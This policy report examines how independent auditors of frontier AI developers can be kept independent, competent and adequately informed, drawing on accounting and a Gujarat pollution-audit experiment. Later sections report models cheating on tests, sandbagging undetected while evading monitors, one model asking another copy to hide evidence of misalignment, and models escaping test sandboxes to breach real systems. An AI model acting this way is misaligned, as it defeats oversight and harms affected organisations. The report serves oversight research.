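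### Audit standards at the end of 2026

Reviewers still have no settled standard to measure against. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no standardized external audits of developers' compliance with their frameworks. In September, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard existed for what a rigorous audit involves. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar gap in a blueprint for a federal framework, which lists third-party audits among its obligations but is "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites".

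Several bodies are working on parts of the problem. INCITS, a US standards committee, is developing a standard for frontier AI risk management and has invited outside contributors, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026). NIST released draft templates for public documentation of AI systems in July. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes NIST's draft evaluation framework, a four-stage method for organizations to build their own tests. It could help Larkfield design better practice break-ins, but Larkfield would still have to decide how many were too many. In October, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, set out plans to develop best practice with companies that could later inform formal standards, though the institute is not seeking to impose requirements.

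The accounting profession has started to adapt its existing methods. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from the accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC. The offering combines SOC 2, an established examination of a service provider's controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Desai, whose own firm sells AI assurance, warns that better methods alone can't guarantee credible results.

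*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three developers hope to launch this body by early 2027, modeled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms. Without government oversight, it would set standards for testing before release and for certifying auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, with the government giving final approval to its standards. That approval matters because, without it, Larkfield and its competitors could agree on 36 together.

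Some audits will begin before any of these standards are ready. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. Their deadline for minimum internal standards for technical safety controls is a month later.

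## Who counts as an independent and qualified reviewer

The value of the audits promised to the White House will depend a good deal on who does them. Reviewers need the skill to find problems and enough independence to report them.

Independence comes in degrees. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a critical account of the field, borrows a test from METR's conflict-of-interest policy. The test asks whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less if everything about the reviewer's possible conflict were published.

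### Seven kinds of dependence

Suppose Larkfield asks a small company called Tarn to check Heron. Tarn could depend on Larkfield because Larkfield owns part of it, pays it, selects it, sets the scope of its review, controls what it publishes, or decides whether it gets access in future. Tarn's staff could also have ties to Larkfield.

If Larkfield owned a third of Tarn, Tarn would be reporting on its own shareholder. An individual auditor who owns Larkfield shares also has a conflict of interest, since she loses money if her findings lower their price. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They stop short of a wider ban because it might leave too few auditors, given how many AI experts own such shares.

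A rival's stake in an evaluator could bias its findings against the developer. According to its *Governance* page, the nonprofit AI lab Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) points out that AEF-1 rules out control of the evaluator by the developer under assessment but doesn't expressly rule out control by the developer's competitor, although the evaluator must disclose any shares the competitor holds. His example is Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as an assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but the finding would be easier to trust if Anthropic hadn't invested. Under a workable rule used by American cardiologists, a guideline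 panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

Payment threatens a reviewer's independence most when it depends on the result. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would prohibit such payment, along with any other significant business between evaluators and frontier developers. But even a flat fee can bias a finding if Tarn can't afford to lose the client. Other professions often treat 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees as the point where it depends too much on one client. If Tarn audited only frontier developers, for equal fees, it would need at least seven clients to stay under 15%, which is more than half of the twelve developers with published safety policies. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that audit firms could take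 on other kinds of work.

Who chooses the auditor matters even if Tarn is scrupulous. Larkfield can interview three auditors and hire the one with a reputation for being the most lenient, and auditors know that leniency wins them work. The remedy is for someone other than Larkfield to choose, or at least for every auditor to work under the same standard terms.

Larkfield could also limit the audit to Heron's public chat service, leaving out the version its engineers use to write code. Tarn's report would then be accurate but miss the greater danger. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen an audit as problems emerge, and to report what they had to leave out and why. A lack of money or time can narrow an audit just as much. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators with too few resources may not achieve much.

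Control over publication is harder to settle. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in the company, with access similar to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not findings that were merely unfavorable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that with such a clause "you've already lost the game in terms of safety". That goes too far, because publishing the methods that defeat Heron's safeguards would help attackers. But Larkfield could easily treat embarrassing material as secret, so it shouldn't decide alone what to redact. Brundage and colleagues propose having the auditor attest that the public summary is fair and an arbitrator settle disputes over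 redactions.

Staff move between reviewers and developers. AEF-1's checklist includes a question about whether evaluation staff simultaneously work for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or hopes to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman cites METR's recent assessment of Anthropic, in which one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job and the recorded answer was still "No". METR disclosed the talks itself, so readers could judge for themselves. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

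The usual remedy for recent employment at a developer is a cooling-off period. In a field this small, a long one could exclude many of the people who understand the models, so Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks under someone else's lead. Cooling-off periods don't address friendships or family ties. Chiodo says embedded auditors get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Fridays, and then find it difficult to criticize people who are almost friends. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that a lead outside investigator of an incident involving OpenAI is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. In cases like these, the reviewer can disclose the tie and, if it is close enough, step aside.

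Dependence on future access may be the hardest kind to remove. Unless a law requires otherwise, Larkfield decides whether Tarn sees its next model, and an evaluator with no models to evaluate has little to publish. Tarn could therefore soften a conclusion to keep its access, even if it took no money. Disclosing this dependence doesn't help much, because every evaluator would have to disclose the same thing. A legal right of access would help. Without one, Larkfield could commit in advance to showing Tarn its next five models, or use several evaluators at once, so that outsiders would notice if it dropped the harshest.

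### Lessons from accounting

Financial auditors have dealt with conflicts of interest for longer than AI reviewers have. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from consulting for it, according to Brundage and colleagues. These fees gave Andersen a reason to keep Enron happy, and the consulting sometimes put it in a position to audit work it had helped design.

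After Enron collapsed, the US Congress restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to their audit clients and created a board to inspect the auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it. Companies still pay their auditors, and the board's inspectors have repeatedly found auditors following checklists mechanically and missing details.

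Credit ratings provide a cleaner comparison, because two agencies can rate the same company. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of one agency paid by the companies it rates and another paid by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This is consistent with fees biasing judgments, although the two agencies may have differed in other ways too.

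### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested this suspicion in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year and measure air and water pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the going price was often too low to cover the cost of taking the measurements. In other respects the rules looked strict. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to recertify every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed false reports.

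The researchers worked with the state regulator on 473 plants over two years. They left 240 plants in the existing system and changed four things for the other 233:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Plants in the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
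- In the second year, they paid by accuracy. The auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, and many of these false readings were just below it. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. Auditors under the old system also understated pollution by an average of 0.30 standard deviations, and the new system reduced that understatement by 50% to 70%. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely.

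Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

The experiment introduced the four changes together, so it can't establish how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could pay its assigned auditor on the side if there were no repeat measurements, and an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency if auditors weren't assigned.

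Not all of the results apply to AI. A second team can return to the same chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutant. A second evaluator could also rerun Heron's forty practice break-ins, if Larkfield had kept the same version of the model. But nobody can measure whether 36 is too high a threshold. The experiment is good evidence for assigning and rechecking reviewers in evaluations, reasonable evidence for compliance audits, and much weaker evidence for adequacy assessments.

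### Who appoints and who pays

Philanthropies and developers both now fund outside assessment of AI. Letting the developer choose and pay the reviewer is quick, and it allows a developer such as Larkfield to pick someone it trusts with its secrets, but the same arrangement failed in Gujarat.

A regulator could assign reviewers instead. That would stop Larkfield from shopping around, but the regulator would need to know what each reviewer was good at. The dozens of audit firms in Duflo and colleagues' study did much the same job, whereas a random draw among AI evaluators might send a specialist in biological weapons to judge Heron's hacking. Drawing at random from reviewers qualified in the relevant risk would be more sensible, if there were enough of them.

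Another option is an industry fund. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pool their money, and that the Frontier Model Forum convene its founding members to make the first contributions. The sums wouldn't be large for this industry. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a months-long audit with substantial inside access might cost $1 million or more. At that price, two audits a year for each of ten developers would cost at least $20 million.

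A funding pool helps only if the developers don't control it. The Frontier Model Forum is the developers' industry body, and if it also distributed the money, a reviewer that was hard on all of them could have its grant cut. In Gujarat, the researchers held the money and the plants had no say over it.

A tax-funded public body could do the reviewing itself. It wouldn't need Larkfield's fees, but it would struggle to match Larkfield's salaries, and a regulator that loses its technical staff ends up relying on the companies it oversees. Brundage and colleagues note that in the 737 MAX case, the US aviation regulator had delegated so much that Boeing certified 96% of the parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management.

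Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers might pay for reviews, since insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular model, because there is so little evidence on the alternatives, but they wanted to see progress by the end of 2026. On the evidence so far, the best arrangement is probably for a regulator to assign reviewers, for their pay to come from a pool that neither they nor developers control, and for someone else to repeat a sample of their work.

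### What a reviewer has to know

An honest reviewer can still miss the danger, so competence needs defining too. Reviewing a frontier developer takes at least four kinds of it.

A tester first needs machine-learning skill, because an unskilled tester makes a model look safer than it is. The tester must be able to build tools like those that raised Heron's break-ins from eleven to seventeen, and to notice if Heron is deliberately underperforming.

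Expertise in the particular risk is a separate qualification from expertise in machine learning. If Heron produces instructions for growing a pathogen, a machine-learning engineer can confirm that the answer is fluent, but it takes a microbiologist to judge whether it would help someone who already has a textbook.

Auditors also need skill in audit method. They have to draw a fair sample of Larkfield's records, notice when an interview contradicts a log, and document the work so that someone else could repeat it.

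Some reviewers need security vetting or a government clearance. Without one, they may be unable to see classified information about how real attackers work, and Larkfield may reasonably hesitate to give them access to the model weights.

Few organizations have all four. Accounting firms know auditing methods, AI nonprofits know machine learning, and governments hold much of the classified knowledge. Pay worsens the shortage, and Kahn (2026) notes in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that the companies due for auditing often hire away the few people who combine technical and governance expertise. Chiodo sets an even higher bar, arguing that an audit team must match the development team role for role because it cannot audit a role it lacks. Taken literally, this would mean duplicating Larkfield's development team in order to audit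 it.

Subcontracting is a more practical answer. Miles Brundage described to Kahn "dream teams" that would draw people from an audit firm, a computer security testing company, an AI safety nonprofit and perhaps a university. In the model he and his colleagues propose, a lead auditor is responsible for the whole audit, including the parts specialists carry out.

Dividing the work among specialists risks leaving gaps. The security testers might assume that the AI team had checked whether an intruder could tamper with Heron's training data, while the AI team assumed that the security testers had. The lead auditor could also be a front for a subcontractor with conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing.

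### How many reviewers there are

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialized nonprofits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI safety evaluation. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, Apollo Research had 15 to 20, and the UK AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The field has probably grown since. The AI Evaluator Forum had eight founding members in December 2025 and, by Bak-Coleman's count, twelve members a year later.

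Three hundred people may be too few to audit twelve developers, even at 25 each, because they specialize in different risks, many of them also do research, and each developer may release several models a year. Brundage and colleagues thought the field could probably provide limited audits for every frontier developer, but not the most demanding kind. If governments required more than the field could supply, some auditors would be tempted to rush.

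The shortage of qualified reviewers also makes independence rules harder to enforce. If a regulator disqualified Larkfield's shareholders, its recent employees and anyone hoping to work there, it might have no qualified reviewers left.

### Hard cases

Suppose Tarn is a nonprofit that takes no money from Larkfield but gets $300,000 of free use of Larkfield's model, Heron. If Tarn uses it all to test Heron, Larkfield has only covered the cost of the test. If Tarn uses some of it for other research, the free use becomes a payment. Tarn should therefore publish how much free use it receives and use it only for the assessment. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, which addresses the problem of fees, but it still relies on them for access.

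A rival laboratory has most of the technical skill a reviewer needs. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published the results. This was useful because each company could try tests that the other's staff hadn't designed. But a competitor gains from a bad finding, and two competitors that test each other regularly could both gain from being lenient. Larkfield would also be foolish to show a rival its training methods, so such reviews will tend to be shallow. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models, but some people told Curi this was unlikely because the competition is so fierce. Cross-testing is best treated as a supplement to independent review.

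A large accounting firm would pass the test on fees, because Larkfield would be one client among thousands. It also knows how to audit, but it would need to bring in AI specialists. To avoid repeating Andersen's mistake, it shouldn't sell Larkfield advice on the controls it audits.

Government institutes do well on ownership, payment and security clearance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) includes nine countries and the European Union, so developers can't easily claim that they have no institute to turn to. But an institute without legal powers depends on Larkfield's goodwill as much as Tarn does, and it may be tempted to be lenient with a leading company from its own country.

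The most awkward case is an evaluator whose donors own shares in developers. Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that fund evaluators. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluator was called "Cleaner Futures". The comparison has some force, because the evaluator's staff know where the money comes from even if donors never contact them. It doesn't establish that any finding was biased. Donors may sincerely want the companies scrutinized, and METR's reviews of Anthropic were often unflattering. Still, METR's own test is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment less, and many would, given this funding. An evaluator could reduce the problem by publishing its main donors' stakes in developers, limiting any one donor's share of its budget, and taking multi-year grants that can't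 be withdrawn over a finding.

Advocates of auditing have similar ties. Brundage worked at OpenAI for seven years before founding AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits but doesn't plan to conduct them. AVERI's donors include current and former employees of frontier developers.

### Registration, accreditation and licensing

Reviewers can be registered, accredited or licensed, and these options differ in how much a reviewer must prove. A registered reviewer gives its details and joins a public list, which makes it easier to find but doesn't show that it is competent. For accreditation, an outside body checks the reviewer's skills and methods against a standard, and clients decide whether to require it. Under licensing, only approved reviewers may do the work, or only their reports are legally recognized.

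Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California has created a registry of evaluators and set standards for independent verification organizations, and that federal proposals would license these organizations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a workshop report on who should qualify in the EU. Brundage and colleagues favor tiered accreditation, with a basic level for everyone and endorsements for specialties such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work on an audit, which would let academics and newcomers gain experience.

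Critics of licensing worry that it protects whoever gets the first licenses. An application costs a ten-person lab about as much as it costs a global firm, and firms that already have licenses help write the next version of the standard. Developers might welcome this, since a few reviewers they know are easier to manage than many they don't. A handful of large organizations dominate product testing, which gives the worry some support. But they dominate partly because they can share laboratories and engineers across many kinds of product, an advantage they would have without licensing. New companies also enter that market every year to test for unfamiliar hazards.

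When clients choose their own reviewers, a crowded market can be worse than a concentrated one, because each additional reviewer gives the client another chance to find a lenient one. Forty-two audit firms worked in the first year of the Gujarat experiment, and competition under the old system helped push prices below the cost of an honest audit. All of those firms were officially certified, so requiring a license wouldn't have fixed the problem.

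Capture is the more serious objection. Brundage and colleagues would give people from outside both the AI and auditing industries significant representation on the licensing body's board, let several governments appoint and remove its members, and fund it from several sources. These precautions are sensible, but most people who know enough to write the standards work for a developer or an evaluator. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organizations that would probably be among the first to qualify. The licensing body could protect itself better by having a second auditor, with the same access, redo a sample of audits from scratch. If Tarn passed Larkfield and the second auditor found that staff had used Heron before anyone tested it, Tarn's connections wouldn't be enough to dismiss the finding.

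## What reviewers need to see, and how that access is kept secure

Even an independent and qualified reviewer can be wrong about Heron if Larkfield provides too little access. The most limited form is black-box access, in which Tarn can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. If Tarn does this through the public product, it learns how Heron responds when customers ask for something dangerous, but much less about what Heron could do for someone who got past the safeguards.

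### Three percent or sixty

Suppose Heron can complete 60% of a set of dangerous biology tasks, but its safeguards block 95% of requests. If Tarn submits 100 tasks, five get through and Heron completes three of them. Tarn therefore sees a success rate of 3%.

That figure describes the safeguards. With the same safeguards, a model that could complete every task would still have scored only 5%. A model half as capable as Heron would also have scored 3% if its safeguards refused 90% of requests. The figure also changes when the safeguards weaken, even though Heron's ability stays the same. If attackers found a wording that got half their requests through, they would succeed 30% of the time. Anyone who stole the weights and removed the safeguards would succeed 60% of the time.

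A careful tester would separate refusals from failures and notice that Heron completed three of the five tasks it attempted. But five attempts are too few to estimate the true success rate precisely. It could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The tasks Heron didn't refuse were probably also the most innocent-looking, so they may not represent the rest.

Higher usage limits help with the first problem. With 2,000 requests, about 100 would get through, and 60 successes would narrow the range to roughly 50% to 70%. Higher limits also let a reviewer measure how often rare behavior occurs. If Tarn sees no sabotage in 100 runs, the true rate could still be about 3%, but after 10,000 runs without sabotage it is unlikely to be above 0.03%. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the limits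 on a commercial product can prevent reviewers from getting statistically significant results. More requests won't fix the second problem, though, because the safeguards still determine which tasks Heron attempts.

Testing a version without safeguards solves this problem. Larkfield can switch off the filters that screen Heron's inputs and outputs, and supply a "helpful-only" version that it never trained to refuse. Tarn runs the 100 tasks again, Heron completes about 60, and Tarn can now say what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed.

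Reviewers need both versions, because the strength of the safeguards matters too. For testing attacks on safeguards, the Frontier Model Forum suggests giving testers a model with representative safeguards. For measuring capability, it says only that a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful". That recommendation is weak, given that using such a version changes Tarn's answer from 3% to 60%.

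### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. The full text can help Tarn tell whether Heron failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it recognized a test and deliberately underperformed.

Reviewers also need to know how a model succeeded. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR used the tests to estimate the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the model could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR didn't consider either figure robust, but a reviewer who saw only the final scores could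 easily have reported the higher one.

However, a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably reveal misbehavior. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. OpenAI concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the reasoning.

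### Retraining the model and looking inside it

One such technique is fine-tuning, in which reviewers train the model further on examples they choose. This can reveal abilities that ordinary prompting doesn't bring out. If Heron's score rose from 20% to 60% after Tarn trained it on a few solved tasks, Heron probably had most of the ability already, since a few examples couldn't have taught it so much. Fine-tuning also shows what someone could do with the model after stealing its weights, or what a customer could do with it if Larkfield sells fine-tuning as a service.

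Log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to choose each possible next word, let a reviewer measure rare outputs directly. Suppose Heron has a one in 10,000 chance of answering a certain request with a particular forbidden sentence. Tarn would need tens of thousands of attempts to estimate that chance by sampling. With log-probabilities, Tarn could calculate it in a single pass by multiplying the probabilities of the successive words.

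Activations are the numbers a network computes as it runs. With access to them, a reviewer can test whether Heron's stated reasons match what happens inside it. Tarn could train a simple detector on activations from cases where Heron was known to be lying, then run it on new cases. If Tarn also had the weights, it could change parts of the network and see how Heron's behavior changed, or calculate which inputs were most likely to break the safeguards instead of guessing.

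These methods are promising but less proven than the others. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluators had piloted this deepest access on a closed model, so the evidence came from models whose weights anyone can download. When Anthropic examined its own models' activations after a series of security incidents in 2026, the results "weakly suggested" that one model's statements sometimes didn't match its internal state. For most reviews today, a version of the model without safeguards and enough time to test it would probably be more useful than access to the weights.

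### Looking inside the company

Tarn can't tell where Heron's abilities came from by examining Heron alone. If the test tasks were in Heron's training data, a high score might show only that it had memorized the answers. Training methods also affect how far a reviewer can trust the written reasoning, because a developer that penalizes a model for writing down bad intentions may teach it to hide them. METR was reassured that OpenAI had avoided training against GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought.

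Internal documents, logs and interviews are the main evidence for a compliance audit, and they can also show whether Heron misbehaved while staff were using it. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR used existing internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. In June 2026, OpenAI told METR about incidents during internal use, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment. METR wanted to know whether future models might simply get better at evading OpenAI's monitoring. It wrote that a traditional pre-release evaluation could not answer this question, which requires deep access to internal systems.

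Deeper access to one kind of information doesn't make up for a lack of access to another. A compliance auditor who suspects that Larkfield skipped a test needs the logs, and the model's weights wouldn't help. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but outsiders still can't see the developer's training records or incident reports.

### From one argument to three grades

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) makes the case against relying on black-box access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) summarizes several of its points. Testers can try only a limited number of inputs, and their choices reflect their own assumptions. Without knowing how a developer built its model, they may also misidentify the cause of its behavior.

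Casper and colleagues also found black-box methods unreliable for detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular trigger sets off. For example, if the trigger were a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be 125 trillion possibilities, and at a million queries a day Tarn would need more than 300,000 years to try them all. Access to the network's internals allows a more directed search, though Tarn still might not find the trigger.

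By 2026, researchers were trying to specify how much access was enough. Charnock and colleagues propose three grades, each of which includes everything in the one before:

| Grade | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Inputs and outputs, including versions without safeguards and the full reasoning | Outline of the training data, the standing instructions given to the model, performance of the safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
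| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning and log-probabilities | Adds detailed descriptions of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients and full access to the filters | Adds a detailed breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Releases that depend on the results |

These grades measure access, unlike the similarly named AI Assurance Levels. AL1 can include a version of the model without safeguards, which Charnock and colleagues still count as black-box access because the tester only sends inputs and reads outputs. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers today.

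The same access label can mean different things. Hurel and colleagues adopted the same three grades four months later but put the raw chain of thought and the model's standing instructions in AL2. A contract promising Tarn "AL1 access" could therefore include or exclude Heron's chain of thought. Until the labels have a standard meaning, contracts should list each item the reviewer can see.

The Frontier Model Forum starts from a different principle, that assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary". This is normal security practice, and Hurel and colleagues recommend something similar. But someone has to decide what is necessary, and Larkfield can't know which logs matter until Tarn has looked at them. Larkfield could instead give Tarn a full index of its records and let Tarn choose which to open.

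### What developers grant in practice

For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR remote access to the final model, a version without guardrails, and the raw chain of thought. That covers much of AL1's model access. OpenAI also provided a setup guide and answered a questionnaire about its internal practices. Government institutes have sometimes seen more. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK and US institutes several versions of their safeguards, and details such as known weaknesses and the scores the filters assigned.

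Outside testers rarely get 20 business days, however. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, lists the periods that companies and testers have disclosed, compiled with AI help:

- METR had seven days with an early version of GPT-4.5. It later spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5, which it received four weeks before release.
- The UK AI Security Institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6.
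- SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, assessed two early versions of GPT-5.5 over eight days in April 2026.

Many companies disclose no figure, so these cases may not be typical. Too little time can leave a reviewer with nothing to report. Apollo Research, for example, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Short deadlines also reduce the value of other access. If Larkfield gave Tarn 4,000 pages of test records and three working days, Tarn would have to choose between reading them and testing Heron.

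Limits on publication can be just as important. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR says there was an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and that the review changed none of METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR thought the evaluation was an excellent step forward but warned readers not to treat it as "robust formal oversight".

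Under such terms, a reviewer who finds something alarming in the internal logs needs the company's permission to publish it, but can freely publish findings based on public information.

### What could leak

Developers have good reason to be cautious about granting access. If someone stole Heron's weights, Larkfield could no longer enforce any safeguard, and the relevant figure would be 60%. Hurel and colleagues cite Meta's 2023 release of its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without adequate protections. The full model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

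Someone can imitate a model without stealing its weights by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation, so even black-box access carries some risk. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models.

A reviewer could also expose trade secrets. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and training records could help a competitor build a similar model. An evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

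The results can be dangerous too, since they may include ways to bypass Heron's safeguards and hazardous information about pathogens. Tarn would have to protect its findings as carefully as Larkfield protects Heron.

### Ways to share without giving things away

The most common protection is a remote interface. Heron stays on Larkfield's servers, and Tarn sends requests over a connection that allows only certain operations. The interface can also give Tarn some deeper access, including fine-tuning and some activations, without letting it copy the weights. But Larkfield may be able to watch Tarn's tests and train the next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that also stop the developer from observing or influencing the tests.

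Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer chip, could keep each side's secrets from the other. Larkfield's model would process Tarn's questions inside the enclave, and only results both sides had agreed to release would come out. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, though only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

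Older methods work well for documents. Tarn's staff could read Larkfield's records on site, in a secure room, on laptops that Larkfield supplies and monitors. In company takeovers, a "clean team" reads a rival's confidential files and reports its conclusions to colleagues who never see the files. An audit firm could likewise have two or three people read Heron's training records. This reduces scrutiny somewhat, because the rest of the audit team can't check their conclusions.

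Vetting reduces the chance that a reviewer will steal or mishandle sensitive material. Larkfield could screen Tarn's staff and inspect Tarn's security before granting access. It should also give the staff accounts that expire automatically, since an intruder could use a forgotten login. Screening and inspection could use up most of a one-week testing window, so Larkfield should complete them before Heron is ready to test.

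Confidentiality agreements cover information that technical controls can't protect, such as what an evaluator remembers after a review. They deter leaks by making the person responsible legally liable, but they can't recover model weights that have already leaked.

### The Royal United Services Institute's framework

In a May 2026 study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense and security think tank, Hurel and colleagues matched types of access, such as querying a model or changing its weights, with the security risks each could create. They rated each combination high, medium or low. The study drew on 39 experts and three workshops, and Google supported the project.

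The ability to change a model's internals ranks as the most dangerous type of access. Someone with this access could remove the safeguards or plant a backdoor. Querying the model and seeing its test results carry the lowest overall risk, but no type of access is risk-free, and even querying rates high for the risk of bypassing safeguards. Stolen passwords and access that outlasts a contract make every other risk worse.

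A "High" rating means that the access would be a main route for the attack, not that the attack is likely. The ratings rest on expert judgment as well as research and public incidents, and many of the study's examples involve ordinary criminals or company insiders rather than evaluators. The study presents the ratings as indicative, to be refined with real data from evaluations. For now, the framework is most useful as a checklist. If Tarn asks to fine-tune Heron, Larkfield can look up what might go wrong and restrict Tarn to an isolated copy instead of refusing.

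For each risk, the study lists technical, procedural and contractual protections, and it makes developers responsible for all the technical ones. It also recommends a common vocabulary, shared standards for granting and revoking access, and a system for reporting incidents so that the standards can improve. It concentrates on harm that people cause, deliberately or by accident, and mostly sets aside the possibility that the model itself will misbehave, an omission that looked more serious two months after publication.

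### When the test environment is the danger

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, found among 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems.

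All three happened during practice exercises built by Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, and neither had noticed. In the case that later worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it.

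Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It revised that view in September after a fuller investigation, and now thinks the models were reckless and tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. It also reported a fourth case, which its first search had missed because it overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic found those transcripts while collecting material to share with METR, so preparing for an outside review had already led it to examine its own records more thoroughly. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR has at least eight weeks to investigate, with wide access to transcripts and to staff, who may share confidential information.

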